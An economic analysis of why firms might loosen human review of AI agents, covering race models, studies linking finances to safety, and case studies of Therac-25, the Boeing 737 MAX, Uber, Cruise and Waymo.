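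The firm may see it differently, because some of the harm is external, meaning it falls on others and the firm doesn't pay for it. If an agent leaks a stranger's medical records, for example, the stranger suffers most of the damage. Let s be the share of the harm that the firm bears. The firm earns 6 − s on each task with review and 9 − 5s without, so it earns more without review whenever s is below 0.75.

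| Share of harm the firm bears | Firm earns with review | Firm earns without review | Better for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.00 | $9.00 | Drop review |
| 50% | $5.50 | $6.50 | Drop review |
| 75% | $5.25 | $5.25 | No difference |
| 100% | $5.00 | $4.00 | Keep review |

A firm that bears half the harm gains $1 a task by dropping review, while the firm and everyone else together lose $1.

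The threshold of 0.75 is the cost of review divided by the harm it prevents, $3 over $4. It rises if the review gets worse. Suppose tired reviewers miss so much that the expected harm with review rises from $1 to $3. Review then prevents only $2 of harm at a cost of $3, and even a firm that pays for all the harm should drop it. Review can also stop being worthwhile if a better model makes so few mistakes that there is little left to catch, so a firm that stops reviewing an agent's work isn't necessarily being reckless.

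A shortage of reviewers also changes the calculation. In the earlier example, one reviewer could check 80 of an agent's 144 daily tasks. A firm that bears all the harm would still earn $4 on each of the other 64 by running them unreviewed, and nothing by leaving them in a queue. With these numbers it should run them, because the net benefit to everyone combined is also $4 a task. But if the harm without review were $10 a task, each unreviewed task would do $1 more harm than good, and a firm that bore half the harm would still earn $4 on it.

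The size of the firm's returns doesn't affect this choice. A firm that makes $1 billion a year and a firm that loses $1 billion both gain 3 − 4s on each task by dropping review. If the firm has already committed to pay for the computing, both options look $1 cheaper and the difference between them stays the same. So the example explains why any profit-seeking firm might give its agents too much freedom, but not why a firm with weak returns would give them more. Weak returns would matter only through some further mechanism, for example if managers who fear bankruptcy stop caring about harm that the firm would have to pay for later.

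### When mistakes cost the seller

A firm can bear much of the harm from its mistakes even if no court makes it pay, because customers who suffer from them may leave. If a mistake that does $5 of damage also loses the firm $5 of future profit, the firm bears the full cost and has a financial reason to keep its reviewers. This works only if the people harmed are customers and know what went wrong.

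Outcome pricing gives the seller another reason to avoid mistakes. Suppose 20% of unreviewed tasks fail, compared with 5% of reviewed ones, and the seller gets nothing for a failure. Its average revenue from a $10 task drops to $8 without review and $9.50 with it. If the harm stays the same, the seller now earns 7 − 5s without review and 5.5 − s with it, so dropping review pays only when s is below 0.375, half the threshold without outcome pricing.

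Intercom's staff say the pricing affects them in this way. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, one said the company now carries "a lot of the risk" of poor performance. Intercom also guarantees up to $1 million if Fin misses its resolution targets. Another employee told the software vendor Sequence that everyone from sales to research now works on getting Fin into more conversations and making it more effective.

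These two goals can conflict. Tommy Bettles, Fin's vice-president of financial planning and analysis, explained at a Chargebee event that revenue depends on how many conversations take place, how often Fin takes part, how often it succeeds and what each attempt costs. Suppose Fin takes part in 800 of 1,000 conversations and resolves 70% of them, earning 560 fees. If it took on all 1,000, including the hardest, and its success rate fell to 60%, it would earn 600 fees. At $0.99 per resolution, the change would increase profit as long as the extra attempts cost less than about $0.20 each, even though failures would rise from 240 to 400.

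Outcome pricing also depends on the definition of success. Intercom's co-founder Des Traynor says the company charges "when we did the work properly", in Bloomberg Intelligence's *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model*. But My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained* (2026) found that Intercom also charges when a customer leaves without asking for more help, and that Intercom's own model decides which conversations count. A customer who gives up or believes a wrong answer could look the same as a satisfied one. Outcome pricing therefore gives vendors much more reason to prevent failures that customers complain about than ones they don't notice.

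### Did Klarna bring people back?

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a firm that automated too much and changed its mind. Its OpenAI-based customer-service assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of the company's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna boasted that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025) and that customers must always be able to reach a person.

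This is evidence for the opposing case, because Klarna decided that worse service was bad for its brand and spent money to fix it. But the company retreated much less than the headlines suggested. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was hiring remote workers in the hope of replacing the few thousand human agents it already paid through outside firms. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "still AI-first" and that, apart from these hires, it wasn't replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski said the headlines were wrong and that AI was getting more of the customer-service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*.

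By early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time staff, up from 700. In November, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced a waiting list for another assistant, which finds and buys products for customers. As a safeguard, Klarna promised customers a person to talk to, but that person can only fix the mistakes that customers notice.

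## Do firms with weak returns take more safety risks?

In the example of the $10 task, whether a firm gained by dropping its reviewers did not depend on its profits. Weak returns can make a firm less careful only if a shortage of money changes something else about the decision, and most economic theories of how this happens involve the threat of bankruptcy. Rivalry can also make firms less careful, even those with plenty of money.

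### Gambling with the lenders' money

The owners of a company can't lose more than they put in. If the company fails, its lenders take whatever is left and the owners get nothing, however large the shortfall. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling pointed out that this gives the owners of an indebted company a reason to prefer risky projects. Economists call the problem risk-shifting.

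Suppose a developer owes $100 million and has to choose how to release an agent. A staged release, with testing at every step, is certain to leave the developer with $90 million. A fast release leaves it with either $130 million or $30 million, with equal probability.

| | Company has | Lenders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | $90 million | $90 million | $0 |
| Fast release, goes well | $130 million | $100 million | $30 million |
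| Fast release, goes badly | $30 million | $30 million | $0 |
| Fast release, on average | $80 million | $65 million | $15 million |

The fast release is worth $10 million less on average, but the owners prefer it because they gain $15 million while the lenders lose $25 million.

Owners can gain from a riskier release well before their company is insolvent. If the company's debt is D, between $30 million and $90 million, the owners get 90 − D from the staged release and an average of (130 − D)/2 from the fast one, in millions of dollars. The fast release is better for them whenever the debt is above $50 million. A company that owes $60 million could release its agent in stages, repay everyone and keep $30 million, but its owners would average $35 million from the fast release.

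Lenders and managers can limit the risks owners take. Lenders know that owners may gamble, so they charge risky companies more or attach conditions to their loans. Managers may also resist a gamble that would cost them their jobs if it failed.

Anthropic's compute commitments are fixed costs, so they work somewhat like debt. But investors value the company so highly that its owners would lose a lot if a gamble failed. Risk-shifting would become a serious worry if growth stalled and the shares lost most of their value while the company still owed the compute payments.

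### Harm larger than the firm's assets

A company can't pay for more harm than its assets cover. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage, and a safeguard that costs $2 million a year would prevent it. The safeguard is worth buying, because it prevents $5 million of damage a year on average. But a firm with assets of $50 million would bear only 10% of the damage, even if the courts worked perfectly, so the safeguard saves it only $0.5 million a year on average. Only a firm with more than $200 million to lose would gain by paying for it.

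*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that studies of environmental damage find strong evidence that firms with weak returns take more safety risks. However, a firm close to bankruptcy would lose its remaining money to victims if an accident happened, so money spent on preventing accidents costs it less than it seems to. Trout notes that this matters little for very unlikely disasters.

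Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, also asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Based on their 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, and several start-ups probably couldn't. Whether OpenAI and Anthropic could depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Anthropic is much richer now, and its reserves, including available credit, are about seven times the $20 billion. But that figure is based on what insurers would cover and doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do.

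Trout was surprised to find that limited assets are not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover accidents. This is only an intuition, but it fits the broader point that owners also care about the profits they would lose if the company ceased to exist.

Evans and Gilpatric, economists whose work Trout discusses, modeled firms that want to survive. A company can fail because an accident ruins it or because it runs out of money. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a ruinous accident this year from 2% to 1%. A company with ample cash can afford the safeguard and is more likely to survive with it. For a company short of cash, the same expense might raise the chance of running out of money from 10% to 12%, so the safeguard makes it more likely to fail. In the model, firms that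 mainly fear accidents may take even more care than is best for society, while firms that mainly fear poor profits take less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to take.

This seems to be the best theoretical argument that weak returns make firms less careful, but it applies only to firms whose survival is in doubt. A firm with disappointing profits but plenty of cash doesn't have this motive to take risks. Trout argues that AI start-ups are under this pressure because they can lose their investors if they stop growing, and that they worry more about falling behind a competitor than about a rare disaster. For a start-up in that position, the pressure from weak returns is almost the same as the pressure from rivals.

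### Racing without money troubles

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race without revenue, debts or investors. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

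Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all n teams start at the same level of safety. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also has a cost, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous. That costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

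s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra rivals and extra enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because cutting corners seldom decides a race between teams of very different ability.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

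| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. When all the teams know where they stand, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows, so a close race is a dangerous one. Public benchmark scores give AI developers a good deal of this knowledge. (More teams don't always make things worse. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.)

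So rivalry can explain thin safety margins even when returns are not weak. But the model fits agents poorly in one respect, because it has a single prize and the race ends when somebody wins it. Among coding agents, Codex was growing faster than Claude Code this August, more than a year after Claude Code's release. A developer that can arrive late and still win customers has less reason to cut its testing short.

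A newer model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), adds limited resources, which firms divide between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). Dividing the same total among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make the outcome either safer or more dangerous. The effect on safety reverses at a critical market size, above which firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. In this model, then, having fewer resources doesn't reliably make firms more dangerous.

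### When competition improves safety

Competition can also make firms more careful, provided that accidents cost them something. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a single developer that sells access to several competing adopters, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot to deal with customers. The model has four stages:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
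2. Each adopter bargains with the developer over the fee for access.
3. Each adopter decides how much more to invest in the safety of its own version.
4. The adopters compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Investment pays for safety training data, which reduces accidents. The adopter loses money on each accident through fines or a damaged reputation. The developer doesn't pay for accidents directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

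Tsoy finds that competing adopters invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An adopter with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the adopter but not the industry as a whole. Suppose there are five adopters with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. If the adopters do at least some of the safety training themselves, their level of safety data is 53% above the most profitable level for the industry under Tsoy's formulas.

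But that is a low standard. With the same numbers, the adopters' level is still about 3% below the level that maximises the combined benefit to firms and consumers. Tsoy's main measure of that benefit also leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers.

The developer may invest too little in safety even by the industry's own standard. Suppose a $7 million improvement would save the adopters $10 million, and bargaining gives the developer half of any saving. The developer would spend $7 million to earn $5 million, so it doesn't make the improvement, even though it and the adopters would together be $3 million better off. The adopters would be willing to pay more as a group, but each bargains alone. The problem is worse when the developer earns its profit on each token than when it charges a flat fee on top of the cost of computing. Metered pricing may therefore weaken developers' incentive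 to make their models safer.

In Tsoy's model, weak returns can also reduce safety at firms that are nowhere near bankruptcy. An adopter in a larger market invests more in safety, because each improvement prevents accidents across more sales. Poor sales make the same improvement less worthwhile, so a struggling firm may cut its safety budget. For the same reason, competition that reduces sales can lower the total investment in safety.

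Tsoy compares several ways for a government to intervene. Fines for accidents increase investment in safety but reduce profits. Audits that enforce a minimum never reduce total investment in safety, although a very strict minimum could persuade adopters to do without AI or drive the developer out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits, but the public pays for them. These results assume perfect enforcement, and Tsoy mentions an earlier model, by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety rules backfire.

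Tsoy's model covers small, common errors, such as offensive language or unqualified legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Trout's argument suggests that this exclusion matters a great deal. A firm that fixes a frequent error pleases its customers and gains on its competitors, while a firm that prevents a rare disaster gets no visible advantage, especially if the victims would have been strangers. Competition could therefore make a customer-service agent more accurate without reducing the small chance that it deletes a company's records. The model also omits the choice of how much an agent may do before a person checks it.

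### A race between volunteers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race game online in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. A race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units of play money, and tied players shared the prize.

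A winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose unsafe development against a rival who always chose safe development would win 121.6 units before accounting for this risk. After accounting for it, the player would average 109 units in the 10% version, 49 in the 60% version and 12 in the 90% version. If both players always chose safe development, they would get 59 units each.

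The data didn't support the researchers' preregistered main predictions. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

After these null results, the researchers ran further analyses, which produced the finding in the paper's title. The best-supported finding is that players copied each other. When a race was tied and a player had just chosen safe, the player's odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe.

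The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26%. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, a lead was estimated to make unsafe play slightly more likely.

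The experiment is evidence about rivalry rather than weak returns. No player owed money or had investors to satisfy, and a player who fell behind was more like a developer losing market share than one losing money. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer's mistakes can hurt other people.

### Airlines, injuries and recalls

Other industries have decades of accident records, so researchers can check directly whether firms become less safe when they do badly financially. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with lower profits had higher rates of accidents and lesser incidents. The link was strongest among the smaller carriers.

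This correlation supports the claim, but bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. For the US airline industry as a whole, there was also no sign between 1955 and 1986 that accident rates depended on profitability.

Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, looked at lost baggage, delays and ticket prices, and controlled statistically for the possibility that poor service causes financial trouble. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress but was higher in bankruptcy than in distress, perhaps because court protection gives an airline some relief from its creditors and lets it plan ahead. Distressed airlines also priced more aggressively, which fits an attempt to raise revenue and market share quickly. However, delays and lost baggage are failures of service rather than safety, and passengers notice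 them at once, so an airline that accepts more delays won't necessarily skimp on engine maintenance.

Workplace injuries provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Cohn and Wardlaw's 2016 paper *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* used several methods to separate the effect of money from that of management. Injury rates rose with debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. A windfall doesn't make managers more competent, so the fall in injuries suggests that a lack of money itself had limited safety.

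In 2017, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam found a similar pattern in product recalls. Firms that had more debt or were closer to financial distress had more recalls. Recalls are a less direct measure, because a firm recalls a product only after someone has found the fault and decided to act on it.

Two other studies, however, suggest that the danger is greatest when a firm is close to its target. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found that injuries were more common at firms that met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group had also increased workloads and cut optional spending.

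Madsen, of Brigham Young University, found something similar in 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, an airline's likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% its performance was above or below its profit goal. If that effect compounds, an airline 30% above or below its goal was about 20% less likely to have an accident than one on target. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety spending to meet a profit goal.

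Rose's and Madsen's results may be compatible, even though the worst performers in Madsen's data were among the safest. Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far it was from its own goal. An airline with chronically low profits may have low goals and meet them every year, which would put it at high risk in both studies. The studies also cover different market conditions, because the US government controlled fares and routes for most of Rose's period and none of Madsen's.

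### Developers with large reserves

The studies of cash shortages are weak evidence about Google or Anthropic. A factory that is short of money can save some by postponing repairs, but Anthropic doesn't need the money it would save by cancelling a month of testing. For such a company, the main drawback of testing is delay, because customers can't pay for an agent that it hasn't released. The studies are more relevant to small developers, which have little to fall back on if investors leave. The link Rose found between low profits and accidents was strongest among smaller airlines.

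The studies of targets apply better to AI developers, because a rich company can miss a forecast as easily as a poor one. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, analysts will publish forecasts of its quarterly results. A developer slightly short of its forecast could bring a release forward or let its agents run longer without approval. If customers are charged by usage, the longer runs would bring in revenue immediately.

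If developers behave like the airlines Madsen studied, a bad miss would make them more careful, and the risky period would be the last few weeks of a quarter in which the target was still within reach. Those weeks may therefore provide better evidence than the months after a shortfall like the one reported at OpenAI.

Rivalry can lead developers to cut corners on safety without being short of money. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut corners even though the model doesn't include finances, and the volunteers copied unsafe rivals with only play money at stake. For a developer with large reserves, rivalry is therefore a better-supported reason for haste than weak returns, although the support comes from simple models and a game.

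The evidence on cash and debt applies most directly to adopters, many of which are ordinary businesses with loans to repay. Dropping a reviewer saves them wages immediately, while any harm comes later, as when a factory postpones repairs. If this happens often, adopters in financial trouble probably supervise their agents less than financially healthy adopters do. McKinsey's survey doesn't test this, because it compared firms by their returns on AI, not their debts.

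## What happened when earlier automation was released too soon?

The studies of airlines and factories link accidents to money, but they don't show who dropped a safeguard or what they knew at the time. Accident investigators can often find out, because they read internal emails and question engineers. In each of the four cases below, a company gave a machine more control and people were hurt.

| Case | What the machine controlled | Safeguard removed or missing | Harm | Evidence of commercial pressure |
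|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Setting up and checking a radiation beam | Hardware interlocks | Six massive overdoses, some of them fatal | Inferred |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Pushing the plane's nose down in certain conditions | Second sensor, pilot training | 346 deaths in two crashes | Documented |
| Uber test car, 2018 | All driving on a mapped route | Automatic emergency braking, second operator | One death | Inferred |
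| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | All driving | A person in the car | One serious injury | Inferred |

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a cancer-treatment machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could fire electrons at shallow tumours or convert them into X-rays for deeper ones. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because a metal filter absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the filter, the patient would get an enormous overdose.

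An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that kept the beam off unless everything was in position. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents this using lawsuits and regulators' files.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The patient should have received 180 rads of radiation but got an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. The machine paused and its screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. Such pauses were routine, and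 a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

AECL had little evidence that the software was safe. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years without an accident. But by the rule of three, that record shows only that the machine would seriously harm fewer than about 1 in 167 patients. Even that assumes that conditions stayed the same, but the operator had become faster with practice, and the fault appeared only when someone edited quickly.

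AECL also had warnings from other hospitals. After an overdose at a hospital in Georgia in June 1985, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could have caused it, and AECL's engineers said it couldn't. After another overdose in Ontario that July, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. Canadian regulators wanted the machine to shut down fully after a dose malfunction, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three. When a hospital in Washington state reported a suspected overdose, AECL replied that its machine couldn't be responsible.

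The Tyler clinic's physicist said AECL told him after the March accident that it knew of no other overdoses. The clinic put the machine back into use on April 7, and four days later it overdosed a second patient. Both Tyler patients died of their injuries.

The best evidence for the value of the interlocks comes from the older Therac-20, which had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use the machine kept tripping its fuses and breakers, sometimes three times a week. A physicist there traced the problem to the editing fault that had caused the Tyler overdoses. The fault was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because that machine had interlocks.

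Leveson and Turner have much weaker evidence for why AECL removed the hardware interlocks. They suggest that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware backups weren't worth the expense, or were trusting software too much. But they cite no AECL document that weighs the cost of the interlocks against safety, and they had to infer most of what they report about AECL's management. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Saving money is a plausible motive, but overconfidence in software would also explain the decision.

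The US Food and Drug Administration declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986. After another overdose in January 1987, US and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop using it for routine treatment. The manufacturer, AECL, included an independent hardware shutdown in its final repair plan that July.

### Boeing: one sensor and a promise about training

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The software relied on one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS kept pushing it down while the pilots tried to pull it up. This happened more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 before the plane crashed,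 killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157.

The fullest account of Boeing's decisions is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own records.

Boeing had clear evidence of danger six years before the first crash. In a simulator test in November 2012, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents repeated the test finding between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines or their pilots, though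 no rule required it to.

In 2015 a Boeing engineer whose job included representing the FAA's interests asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds, but the company didn't repeat its failure analysis. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

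A flight on the day before the Lion Air crash shows how much this information could have helped. MCAS malfunctioned on the same plane, but a third pilot in the cockpit worked out the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that was forcing the nose down. They landed safely. Their captain didn't record the fix, so the next crew, who had no third pilot to help them, didn't know about it.

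The records also show why Boeing wanted to play down MCAS. Boeing had agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to $391 million on this contract alone. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system.

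Boeing's managers also rejected an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The company cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

This is strong evidence that commercial pressure weakened safeguards, but it isn't evidence about weak returns, because the MAX sold very well. Lion Air's $22 billion order for 737s in 2011, most of them MAXs, was the largest in Boeing's history at the time. The committee attributes the pressure to competition with Airbus, whose new A320neo was the MAX's main rival. Boeing had also promised a customer that pilots would need little training for the plane, and would have had to pay the customer if they needed more. Intercom has a milder version of the same incentive, because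 it guarantees to pay up to $1 million if its customer-service agent misses its resolution targets.

The crashes had other causes besides commercial pressure. The committee also faulted the FAA's oversight and described maintenance problems at Lion Air. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had complied with the rules. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, and it was still grounded 18 months later.

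### Uber: a car that waited for its operator

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself on a mapped route, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

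| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and discarded its record of her movement at each change |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

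According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber programmed the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car still couldn't avoid a crash after the pause, it wouldn't brake hard to reduce the impact. The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off while it was driving.

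Without the pause, the car would probably have hit the woman at a much lower speed. It was about 22 metres from her when it detected the emergency. If it had started braking then, taking a tenth of a second to engage the brakes and slowing at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at roughly 20 mph instead of 39.

All this left the operator as the main safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had used two operators in each car but had removed the second. It had also installed a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It regarded prolonged distraction as a typical result of supervising automation that usually works.

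Uber knew its system was experimental and would sometimes fail, so it had reason to supervise the system closely. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

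Those conclusions don't establish a financial motive. One operator costs less than two, and Uber as a whole was making large operating losses, so this case is a plausible example of weak returns leading to haste. But Uber had also given operators a tablet that made monitoring simpler, and its managers may have believed that one person could now do the job. The braking pause had an engineering reason, because it is dangerous for a car to brake hard for obstacles that aren't there.

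After the crash, Uber adopted safeguards that it could have had in place before. It brought back the second operator, restored Volvo's emergency braking, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and allowed its own system to brake hard to reduce an impact.

### Cruise: what the regulators weren't told

Cruise, a robotaxi company that was 80% owned by General Motors (GM), had its worst accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. Cruise says its car couldn't have avoided hitting her. But the car then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her with it. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision. A person in the car might have realised that it was wrong here, but the remote assistance staff didn't stop the car. An internal investigation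 couldn't establish exactly what they saw, according to Fortune (2024).

Cruise then made matters worse by how it dealt with regulators and the press. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that staff had intended to show regulators the full video in meetings, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Staff never told regulators in those meetings that the car had dragged the woman, preferring to let the "video speak for itself", Fortune (2024) reported. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete version because it was fixated on blaming the human driver.

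California suspended Cruise's licence in October 2023, on the day GM reported its quarterly earnings. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel's investigation can't settle whether Cruise expanded too quickly to please its owner, GM, as many people remember. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that both companies were the law firm's clients, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Evidence that GM pushed Cruise to grow faster would most likely be in GM's discussions. The investigation does document Cruise protecting its reputation after an accident, which is a different failure from releasing a car too soon.

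The available figures also don't show that Cruise's cars were unusually dangerous. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police. But the researchers didn't have Cruise's mileage, so they couldn't calculate its crash rate.

### Waymo: a better record, with limits

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is the usual counterexample. Waymo calculates that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The calculation covers more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

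Waymo also claims 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a difference of 55, which implies about three such crashes instead of an expected 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right. The record is even weaker evidence about rarer disasters. If a type of catastrophe had never happened in 270 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one every 90 million miles, by the rule of three.

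The insurance institute's researchers used older data and got a similar but less favorable result. They found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. The two percentages cover different kinds of crash and different years, so the gap doesn't mean that Waymo exaggerated.

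Waymo added rides quickly but was cautious about new kinds of road. Its weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*) and have since passed half a million. By November 2026, it offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

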